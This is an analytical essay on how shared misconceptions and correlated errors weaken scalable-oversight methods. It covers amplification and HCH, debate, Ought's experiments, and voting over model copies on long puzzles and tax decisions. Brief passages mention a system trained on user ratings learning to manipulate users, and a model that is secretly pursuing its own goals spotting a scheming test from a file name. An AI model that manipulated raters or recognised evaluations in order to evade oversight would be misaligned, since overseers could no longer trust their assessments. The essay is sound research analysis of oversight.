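Jervis's argument is more convincing for some parts of the estimate than for others. In December 2000, before the tubes appeared, the agencies had seen no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. Before Curveball, they thought only that Iraq could have biological weapons. Before analysts misread the truck images, they thought that Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent but had not resumed large-scale production. Without the flawed evidence, the agencies would probably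 have stayed closer to these views. They would still have been wrong about chemical weapons, but they might not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One reason for doubt is that the Department of Energy reached that conclusion without the tubes.

To get the whole answer right, the agencies needed to learn that Saddam had ordered his stockpiles destroyed in 1991. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he wanted UN sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. Only a handful of his advisers knew of some of these decisions. Iraqi generals believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons in the war, although they knew nothing about it themselves. More informants, even senior ones, might therefore have repeated the same mistake in good faith.

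## Amplification with copies of one human or one model

The Iraq Survey Group could search the country and show which parts of the 2002 estimate were wrong. Researchers designed amplification for questions that nobody can check this way, at least not in time. Copies of one human or one model answer every part of the question, so any misconception that human or model holds can affect every answer.

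Training a machine-learning system requires a way to score its answers. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on an image. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. No single person can take in enough information to judge a transit plan, and learning from how such plans turn out means waiting about ten years for each result. Developers could instead score something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard to raise that score may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues proposed building the score from smaller judgments that a person can make.

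### A tree of copies

*Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the idea by the research organisation Ought, begins with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that she sees its answer at once. If each copy can delegate to 100 more copies, 10,101 people work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours.

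HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's idealised version, in which the copies can go on delegating. Suppose a transport planner has to decide whether a city should build a tram line or a busway. The tree works like this:

1. The planner splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. A copy of the planner takes each sub-question, without seeing the others, and splits it again. The copy responsible for usefulness might ask about passenger numbers, journey times and reliability.
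3. After four rounds of splitting there are 3⁴ = 81 leaf questions, which copies answer directly.
4. Each copy higher up combines the answers it receives and passes the result on, until the original planner can decide.

The copies answer different questions, so this is decomposition rather than averaging. The planner usually combines their answers by judgment rather than by a formula, so her misconceptions can affect the combination as well as the answers themselves.

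### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody can hire 10,101 copies of a planner, so Christiano and colleagues build up the tree's abilities gradually in a model. They call the human H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question, puts sub-questions to copies of X, and gives a final answer. A computer records all her decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate her, which reduces the amount of work she has to do.
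3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

H or H′ answers questions with the help of copies of X (amplification), and X then learns to reproduce those answers (distillation). At first X answers at random, so H can answer only what she could have answered alone. Once X has learned these simple answers, H can use copies of X to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers in a completely different way.

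Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and X must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. For 20 moves, one copy of X computes the item's position after the first 10, and another computes where the next 10 take it from there. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split each task, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers.

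These experiments couldn't show what a misconception would do. A hand-written program with a sound method of splitting questions replaced the human, and the simplest questions, such as where a single move takes an item, automatically received the correct answer. The remaining errors came from X, and they compounded. On the task with the 64 items, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X to answer one question correctly.

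### Voting against random failures

If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and any bad decision spoils it, the answer will be bad about 10% of the time. Several rounds of amplification could make failure almost certain. In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification.

He assumed that each agent is bad with probability ε and otherwise good, where a bad agent tries to cause harm. Three randomly drawn agents discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

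At least two of the three agents are bad with a probability of about 3ε², and then the scheme fails. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. Let q be the chance that the bad agent's proposal wins in that case. Then

failure probability ≈ 3εq + 3ε².

Picking a proposal at random makes q one-third and leaves the failure probability at about ε. If the good agents always recognise the bad proposal, q is zero and the failure probability falls to the order of ε². Partial recognition also helps. With ε at 1% and q at 10%, the failure probability is about 0.33%, and repeating the procedure could reduce it further.

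However, the good agents may not be able to recognise each other's answers as good. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the 100 at random. Two good agents will rarely pick the same answer. If neither can tell that the other's answer is good, voting can't single out the bad one, and the failure probability stays at 1%. Computer engineers who run a calculation three times avoid this problem because all the correct runs give the same result.

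Plans with several steps are harder still. An agent may propose a first step that makes sense only as part of a plan the others don't know, so the agents must agree on a common plan before they can take over from each other. They also need roughly equal abilities, since a bad agent that is much cleverer than two good ones may be able to persuade them.

The planner's tree avoids these complications if each leaf question has one right answer. Suppose each copy gets its leaf wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, and one wrong leaf spoils the final answer. The chance that at least one of the 81 leaves is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁸¹, or 56%. If three copies vote on every leaf, the majority is wrong on a given leaf 0.03% of the time, and the chance of a spoiled answer falls to about 2.4%. The table compares these independent errors with a misconception that makes every copy fail together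 on 1% of top-level questions.

| Copies voting on each leaf | Spoiled by independent errors | Spoiled by a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1% |

Without voting, the misconception is much less dangerous than the independent errors, because the errors it causes all fall on the same few questions. Voting almost eliminates the independent errors, but the misconception still makes 1% of answers wrong, however many copies vote.

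Voting also has to reduce failures by more than amplification increases them. Suppose that X learns the voted answers perfectly, so that each copy in the next round fails as often as the whole tree did in this one. With three votes per leaf, a failure rate of 1% becomes 2.4% after one round, 13% after two and 97% after three. A failure rate of 0.1% falls to 0.02% and keeps falling. The break-even failure rate ε, where 81 × 3ε² = ε, is about 0.4%. Christiano makes the more general point that if voting reduces failures from ε to the order of ε², and amplification only multiplies them by a constant, reliability improves as long as ε starts small enough.

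### When every copy fails on the same question

All this assumes that the agents fail at random. The first commenter on the proposal pointed out that it requires a small chance of failure on every input. If the agents are very likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes failure on them even more likely.

Two policies can have the same average failure rate and respond to voting in opposite ways. Suppose one fails 1% of the time on every yes-or-no question, while the other fails 60% of the time on one question in 60 and never on the rest, which also averages 1%. Taking the majority of three votes lowers the first policy's failure rate to 0.03% but raises the second's to 1.08%, because the majority is wrong 65% of the time on the hard questions. If those questions turn up at random among the 81 leaves, voting increases the second policy's chance of a spoiled answer from 56% to 59%.

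The commenter guessed that Christiano meant a different kind of failure, in which an agent stops accepting correction regardless of the question it receives. But he then asked how this could happen without a particular input causing it. Copies of a model are identical until they receive different inputs or make different random choices. Random choices can cause a slip in one copy that another avoids, but they are less likely to remove a belief the model learned in training.

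Six days later, Christiano published a proposal that treated bad inputs as a separate problem, security amplification. He measured an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it fail. His method, meta-execution, breaks up the input so that no copy has to look at all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". If one copy handles only the word "solitaire" and another treats the sentence as a list of unseen words that it can ask about, perhaps no copy will read the whole phrase. According to a later post, *Universality and security amplification*, a group might answer a query this way without any member considering anything as complex as the query.

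Splitting the question up could help with errors that only a complicated input triggers. But if the planner overestimates how readily drivers switch to trams, she will make the same mistake when she answers the short leaf question "What share of drivers would switch?"

Christiano considered intuitions that a person can't break down any further. He thought that changing the argument around an intuition could make it less dangerous, and that if an error survived every such test, it would no longer be clear why anyone should call it a vulnerability. That is reasonable for value judgments, where a person's considered opinion may be the only standard. But the city can check an estimate of the share of drivers who switch by counting them after the line opens. Christiano was unsure whether meta-execution could work at all, and later added a note that it couldn't provide security on its own.

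### Why the process may not expose the misconception

The planner's copies will overestimate the tram's passenger numbers, its fare income, the reduction in traffic and the improvement in air quality. All four estimates depend on the same belief that drivers will switch to the tram, so they are not four separate reasons to build it. The planner also chose the sub-questions. If she is sure that drivers will switch, she has little reason to ask whether they did so in other cities. The answers she gets agree with what she already thought, so she has little reason to doubt them.

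All 81 leaves would belong to one group under the rule that reactor analysts use for valves with shared data, unless the answers came from outside the planner's head. The planner has only copies of herself to consult, whereas the US intelligence agencies had centrifuge experts in another department who objected to the judgment about the aluminium tubes.

Training doesn't provide a check either. Christiano and colleagues explain that "there is no external objective to guide learning", because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human combines the sub-answers. Developers can measure how closely X matches the amplified system, but if that system is wrong about trams, X will be wrong too when it matches perfectly.

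Distillation may remove random errors but keep consistent ones, which are more dangerous. X learns from many answers, and random errors in them tend to average out, so X can become more accurate than the typical answer it learned from. But X learns a consistent error like any other regularity. In the next round, H′ receives the error in an ordinary answer from X, with no sign of the belief that caused it.

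The error can also grow from round to round. Suppose the first answers are 1.5 times the true values, and in each round the amplified system multiplies two answers from the round before. After three rounds, the results are about 26 times the true values. Much of the error would cancel if the planner were comparing two tram routes, but she is comparing a tram with a busway, and her misconception favours the tram.

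*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar danger in using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Someone has to combine the agents' findings into an overall probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the final assessment doesn't allow for that correlation, it could be badly wrong even if each finding is correct within its stated uncertainty.

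Bowkis and colleagues also expect the agents to make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might test a model for scheming with a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name could reveal the test to the model. A copy of that agent reviewing the work might overlook the problem. Human reviewers could catch some of these mistakes, but training on human approval tends to leave the ones they miss.

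### Looking for the mistaken premise

The planner could use some of her copies to question her assumptions, with prompts such as "What would have to be true for the tram to fail?" or "Which of my beliefs about drivers could be wrong?" Voting corrects an error only if a majority of the copies get the answer right, but a single copy can find a decisive objection. If each of 81 copies has an independent 5% chance of noticing the flaw, there is a 98% chance that at least one will notice it and almost no chance that a majority will.

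This seems to be the best reason to hope that amplification can correct a misconception from within, but it depends on the copies already having the relevant knowledge. For example, the planner may have once read about a tram line whose passengers had mostly come from buses, but not thought of it when she estimated how many drivers would switch. If she has never come across anything like that, none of the 81 copies can find the objection.

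She must also recognise a good objection. Eighty-one copies will raise plenty of bad ones, and she has to judge every objection with the same beliefs that misled her. People gained only a little accuracy when Herzog and Hertwig had them question their own first answers.

Asking the same question in different ways can expose inconsistent answers. If one copy says that 30% of drivers will switch to the tram and another says that 90% will go on driving, at least one of them is wrong. Christiano and colleagues used a similar check in their experiments, where the program returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Such checks can catch slips and errors that depend on wording. But if the planner consistently believes that 30% will switch, her copies will also say that 70% will go on driving, and the check will miss the error if she is wrong.

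Outside data is more promising. The people in Ought's thought experiment have computers, so a copy could look up passenger counts from other cities instead of guessing, which would correct every answer that depends on them. But the planner still has to decide to look, and to judge which cities are similar enough. There may also be very little data on the questions that most need amplification.

Human supervisors can provide outside information too. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check AI models' output. They found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models become more capable. Mixing different models might help for the same reason, to the extent their errors differ.

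### Arguments that tolerate wrong answers

Another approach is to accept that some answers will be wrong and rely only on conclusions that would hold despite the errors. Researchers have developed this mainly for debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a human judges the points they disagree on. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving separates random errors in the human's answers from systematic ones. Repeating the same question is enough to deal with random errors, but systematic errors require different questions.

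Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions, and he chooses which ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many wrong answers, whichever questions they were on.

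Irving explains that the difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose the planner is wrong on 1% of the questions she normally meets, and the ones she gets wrong are all about drivers. If 30 of the 81 leaves concern drivers, she is wrong on 37% of the leaves. But letting Bob change her answers to 1% of all the questions anyone might ask her would be too generous, because he could then change every answer related to trams and defeat any argument for the tram, however good.

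A reader raised a similar objection with an example about computer programs, and asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to use larger and more expert teams, with more time, where such teams are known to give better answers. Another was to increase ε until the system stopped making progress and then reduce it slightly. The value of ε would then depend on how cautious developers can be without stopping progress, rather than on how often people are wrong.

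*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of an argument that tolerates errors. The paper was written to solve a different problem, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the faulty one. For example, Alice might claim that a very large number is prime, and divide all the smaller numbers into ranges that supposedly contain no factor of it. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains a factor may be practically impossible.

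In this protocol, Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the faulty part. Alice earns a reward only if she can identify a probability that is too high or too low and say which. The debate then moves to the subclaim she chose. In the last round, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Here ρ measures sensitivity, not correlation. The original version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses the separate probability of error for each subclaim.

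Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most studies say so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 if two-thirds of the studies support the drug. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion instead required 81 subclaims all to be true, ρ would be 81 and the bound would rise to 81%. An argument is much safer when its conclusion can still hold if some of its subclaims are wrong.

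This still doesn't protect against the planner's misconception. The theorem assumes the human's judgments in the last round are correct. If the planner is the judge and firmly believes that drivers will switch, the protocol rewards debaters for agreeing with her. Stability limits the effect of small probabilities of error, but on this question her probability of error is close to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

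### Ought's experiments with different people

Ought tested whether people could solve problems in small pieces, with each person seeing little of the whole. In its 2018 relay experiments, participants worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes each and passed their notes and code to the next person. Ought reports that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, but solved only four. This is weak evidence about whether the method can work, because 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts and some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone.

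The longest relay had 41 players. One line of their code contained a mistake that was still there at the end, probably because nobody had time to understand enough of the program to find it. Using different people doesn't prevent shared errors if everyone builds on the same earlier work.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people split questions, mostly from a school reading test, into trees of smaller questions. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds for each part. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two. Ought described these experiments as exploratory and said that splitting up the work seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

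The most informative experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews they hadn't read. An expert read each review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each step of the argument went to at least four judges, who saw only that step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

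Without any evidence, the judges did no better than chance. With the best settings for the full arguments, Ought accepted 11 of the 49 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and two other settings it reports gave the right answer only 55% and 59% of the time.

Those best settings used almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for each step, so one sceptical judge could often block a claim. This worked because the judges disagreed widely. Copies of one judge would probably disagree less. If that judge overlooked a flaw, all the copies might overlook it too and let the claim through, although they might also reject fewer true claims.

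Even different people shared some errors. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those that supported false claims. With a less strict setting, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but there was no evidence that he was glad about its politics. He was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The expert had split the claim in a way that made this gap easy for every judge to miss.

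These experiments couldn't test the central risk of amplification, because different people chose the subclaims, argued against them and judged the steps. Someone who had read the whole review also supplied the correct answer in the film experiment. In amplification, copies of one human or one model would do all the work, and nobody would have the correct answer.

A researcher could measure the effect of using one mind by having the same person judge every step of some arguments and different people judge the steps of others, then comparing how often the steps fail together. However, a person judging every step would remember the earlier ones, unlike a fresh copy in the tree. Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can start a new copy for every step.

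## One model executing every step of a long task

Two experiments with language models started a fresh copy of the model for every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a voting rule to have one model solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) applied the same rule to a puzzle of fewer than 300 moves, and at some sizes it failed every time. The main difference is that errors were rare and spread out on the million-move puzzle, but clustered on the shorter one at a few steps that the model usually got wrong.

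In both experiments, several copies of the model vote on each step, and the task succeeds only if every winning answer is right. Correlation between failures in different steps usually makes success more likely, so the danger is that copies voting on the same step make the same error.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models wrote out the whole solution themselves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

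Even a very good model will almost certainly fail at a task this long unless it has some way of correcting errors. If it gets 999 moves in 1,000 right and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run with 20 disks is less than 1 in 10^455.

Meyerson and colleagues call their system MAKER. It works like this:

1. A new call to the model handles each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the position after it.
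2. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Then

chance of a correct decision = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and change every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the new one. All the sequences pair up in this way, so the odds that the vote picks the right answer are also (p / (1 − p))^k.

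| Chance that one vote is right | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |

In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and adding votes then helps only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If each vote is more likely to be wrong, adding votes does harm. When the wrong votes are spread across several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more popular.

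When every step is above the threshold, voting takes surprisingly few calls. For a 95% chance of a perfect run of a million steps, k has to be 3 if the error rate is 0.1%, 4 if it is 1%, and 8 if it is 10%. A billion steps at an error rate of 1% would need only k = 6, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

Christiano proposed similar voting for reliability amplification, and it suits this task because correct copies give identical answers.

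Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating error rates on random steps and comparing them with prices. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the company's smaller and cheaper gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models. A more expensive model would have cost more overall even if it never made a mistake. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less dependable. The researchers set k to 3, which means at least 3.1 million calls, and say the choice of model saved thousands of dollars.

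The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It would also have done so under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a person could write a short program to solve the puzzle, but they were testing whether a model can carry out instructions reliably. The prompt gave the model the strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

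This strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, the same instructions would move the stack to the second peg instead of the third. Every copy would follow the instructions correctly and the votes would agree, but the final result would be wrong. Voting can only correct mistakes in carrying out the instructions, so it would not catch an error in the instructions themselves.

Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let the model choose the plan. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem and voted on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. There are well-known correct ways to split a multiplication problem, so this is little evidence of how the system would do on questions where the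 model may misunderstand what the parts are.

### Correlated errors in the million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether copies of the model repeated each other's mistakes by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps. The model got no step wrong both times, and they concluded that the errors were sufficiently uncorrelated.

That test would miss a small number of very hard steps. As with the two reactor valves, the chance of a double failure depends on both the average error rate and its variance. If every step had a 0.1% error rate, about one step in the full task would have two wrong votes.

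If 100 of the million steps have an error rate of 50%, they raise the average error rate by only 0.005 percentage points but add about 25 steps with two wrong votes. The run will almost certainly fail, because each of these 100 steps has a 50% chance of going wrong however large k is. A random sample of 10,000 steps would include about one of them, and would have a 78% chance of containing no step with two wrong votes.

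The full run showed some correlation between errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. They expected no more than one or two such steps if error rates were equal, but found many more when they allowed long responses and used a program to repair badly formatted ones.

Discarding those responses reduced the number. Roughly 0.1% of short responses were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than around 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In one long response, the model made an early mistake and then went in circles until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The benefit came from removing errors that tended to fall on the same steps.

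Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The two answers made the same move but recorded different positions afterwards, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other with it on top. MAKER counts votes for the move and the position together, so the votes from this one misreading were split between two answers. If the copies had also agreed on the position, the wrong answer would have been harder to outvote.

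Meyerson and colleagues don't know why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that one bad wording can't cause the same error in every vote. But this would help only if the error depends on the wording.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Pushkin and Abbe used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour, and the aim is to swap the two colours. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and each call returned one move and the resulting board.

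The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, as reported in the paper's March 2026 version. With voting, an answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted, as in MAKER. The last column gives the results for LEAD, Pushkin and Abbe's own method.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
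| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Task length doesn't explain these results. With 16 checkers per colour, the puzzle takes 288 moves, and voting raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96%. Voting should help in this way when errors are scattered and each step is more often right than wrong. With 15 checkers per colour, the puzzle takes only 255 moves, but GPT-5.2 never solved it, with or without voting.

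Pushkin and Abbe estimated the error rate of each step by asking the model for that step many times. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was below 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with 12 or more checkers per colour, a few had error rates above 50%. GPT-5.2 had similar peaks in its error rate with 15 checkers per colour.

By the voting formula, a single step that the model gets right 39% of the time would lower the success rate for the whole puzzle to about 20% at k = 3, even if the model never failed at any other step. Raising k to 10 would lower it to about 1%. Yet one such step would barely change the average error rate over all the steps.

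The models mostly chose the right move but wrote down the wrong resulting board. On one of o4-mini's hardest steps, all 50 attempts made the correct move, but they split 33 to 17 between two versions of the board. The usual mistake was to leave one red checker out of a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. In the Towers of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes the list easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbe suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, but haven't tested this.

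Working one move at a time also makes such an error permanent, because the next copy receives a board with a checker missing and has no earlier board to compare it with. Even so, single steps worked better than letting the model make as many moves as it could before starting a new call. Pushkin and Abbe ran both versions at a low reasoning setting, and some of the hard steps might stop being hard at a higher one.

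### Looking several moves ahead

LEAD keeps the separate calls but sometimes asks for more than one move:

1. Eight copies each predict the next move and board. If they all agree, the system accepts their answer.
2. If they disagree, new copies each write out the next eight moves. Some start from the current board and others from boards one, two or three moves earlier (at most two earlier for o4-mini).
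3. Each of these sequences includes the disputed move, and casts a vote for it.
4. The system repeats this until one answer is three votes ahead.

Looking ahead may help because a wrong board can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then go back and correct the board within the same response. Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy per step, but it improved both models' accuracy on the hardest steps.

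Starting from an earlier board seems to help even more. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers per colour, sequences that started at that step got it right 50% of the time. Those that started one move earlier got it right 74% of the time, and those that started two or three moves earlier always got it right. If the four starting points contribute equally, votes are right 81% of the time on average. The voting formula then gives about a 99% chance of a correct decision at k = 3, compared with 50% when every sequence starts at the hard step. Reaching the same question from a different board is evidently enough for the model to avoid repeating the mistake.

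LEAD still depends on some of the copies getting the step right. If all eight agree on a wrong answer at the start, the system accepts it without looking ahead. The chance of this is 1.7% for a step on which the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, but it rises to 43% if the model makes the mistake 90% of the time and 92% at 99%. LEAD is therefore good at correcting frequent mistakes but likely to miss one that the model makes almost every time.

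A different model could expose such a mistake if it doesn't share it. Pushkin and Abbe compared where errors fell for o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking on puzzles with 13 checkers per colour. They measured the total variation distance between each pair of models, which is 0 if the errors have the same distribution over the steps and 1 if they never fall on the same step. Every pair differed by more than one model differed from itself in separate sets of runs. (They had only one set for DeepSeek.)

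Different steps are therefore hard for different models, though o4-mini and GPT-5.2 are both weak at copying long rows. Suppose four models vote equally often on a step that one of them gets right 40% of the time and the others 99% of the time. The average vote is right 84% of the time, and the decision is right over 99% of the time at k = 3. Pushkin and Abbe suggest combining models this way but didn't try it.

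### Five decisions that must all be right

The steps in these puzzles all require the same kind of answer. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied a shorter chain of five different decisions about value added tax on a sale. The model has to classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the tax rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier (a reverse charge).

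Santos wrote a program that generated 40 artificial cases and the correct decisions for each. In four arrangements, a controlling program divided the decisions among one, two, three or five workers, all using the same model. In another, a single agent made all the decisions without the controlling program. Santos ran every arrangement five times per case. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer and how many of 200 runs first went wrong at each decision. No run first went wrong at classification or exemptions.

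| Arrangement | Accuracy | First error: country | First error: rate | First error: reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 6 | 1 | 39 |

A moderate split did best, but 40 cases are too few to be sure. Two workers scored 11 percentage points higher than one (95% confidence interval 1 to 21), but the difference was no longer significant after Santos corrected for four comparisons. A single agent with a longer prompt, using nearly as many tokens as the two workers, scored 76.5%, so the two workers may have done better only because they used more text.

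The counts also suggest why the finest split did worse. With five workers, 193 of the 200 runs were still correct when they reached the reverse-charge decision, and the last worker got 154 of these right, or 80%. With two workers, 185 runs were still correct at that point, and 166 of these ended correctly, or 90%. Inherited mistakes can't explain this difference, since all of these runs were correct up to that decision. The last of the five workers may have lacked some of the context that a worker handling more of the case would have.

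Santos says that the accuracy of a chain can differ from the product of its steps' accuracies "in either direction", higher when errors cluster on the same cases and lower when they are dispersed. This is a remark about the model of the chain, not a finding, since Santos doesn't estimate a correlation. It is correct, but clustering can raise accuracy much more than dispersion can lower it. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, independent errors give a chain accuracy of 77.4%. If all the errors fall on the same cases, accuracy is 95%, which is 17.6 percentage points higher. If no two errors fall on the same case, it is 75%, which is 2.4 points lower than with independent errors.

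Santos also mentions errors that arise when one worker passes its results to another. These can lower the chain's accuracy by much more than 2.4 points, but only by making the steps less accurate. A researcher who measures each step on its own, with perfect inputs, and multiplies the results will overestimate the chain's accuracy, even if the errors are independent.

In another test, Santos replaced one worker's decision with a wrong one in the correct format. This lowered accuracy in every arrangement of workers, and lowered it most where the work was most finely divided. The system recovered much better when a worker timed out, because it could detect the failure and ask again.

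### Does correlation make complete success rarer?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that correlation between errors is a major reason AI agents fail at long tasks. They write that if each step fails with probability ε and the failures are positively correlated, the chance that the whole task fails is at least proportional to ε·e^(ρT), where T is the number of steps. They call this "exponentially worse than the independent case".

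Positive correlation between failures makes a two-step task more likely to succeed. If each step fails 10% of the time, a covariance of 0.01 between the failures raises the chance that both steps succeed from 81% to 82%.

With more than two steps, positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee a better chance of complete success than independence gives. Suppose three steps each fail 10% of the time, and that in 1.01% of cases they all fail together while every other failure occurs alone. Each pair then has a slight positive correlation, but the chance of complete success is 72.0%, compared with 72.9% for independent failures. Whatever the correlation, that chance can't fall below 70%, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is Tε for T steps that each fail with probability ε. The failure probability therefore can't keep growing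 exponentially with T, so the claim is wrong as a statement about correlation at a fixed failure rate per step.

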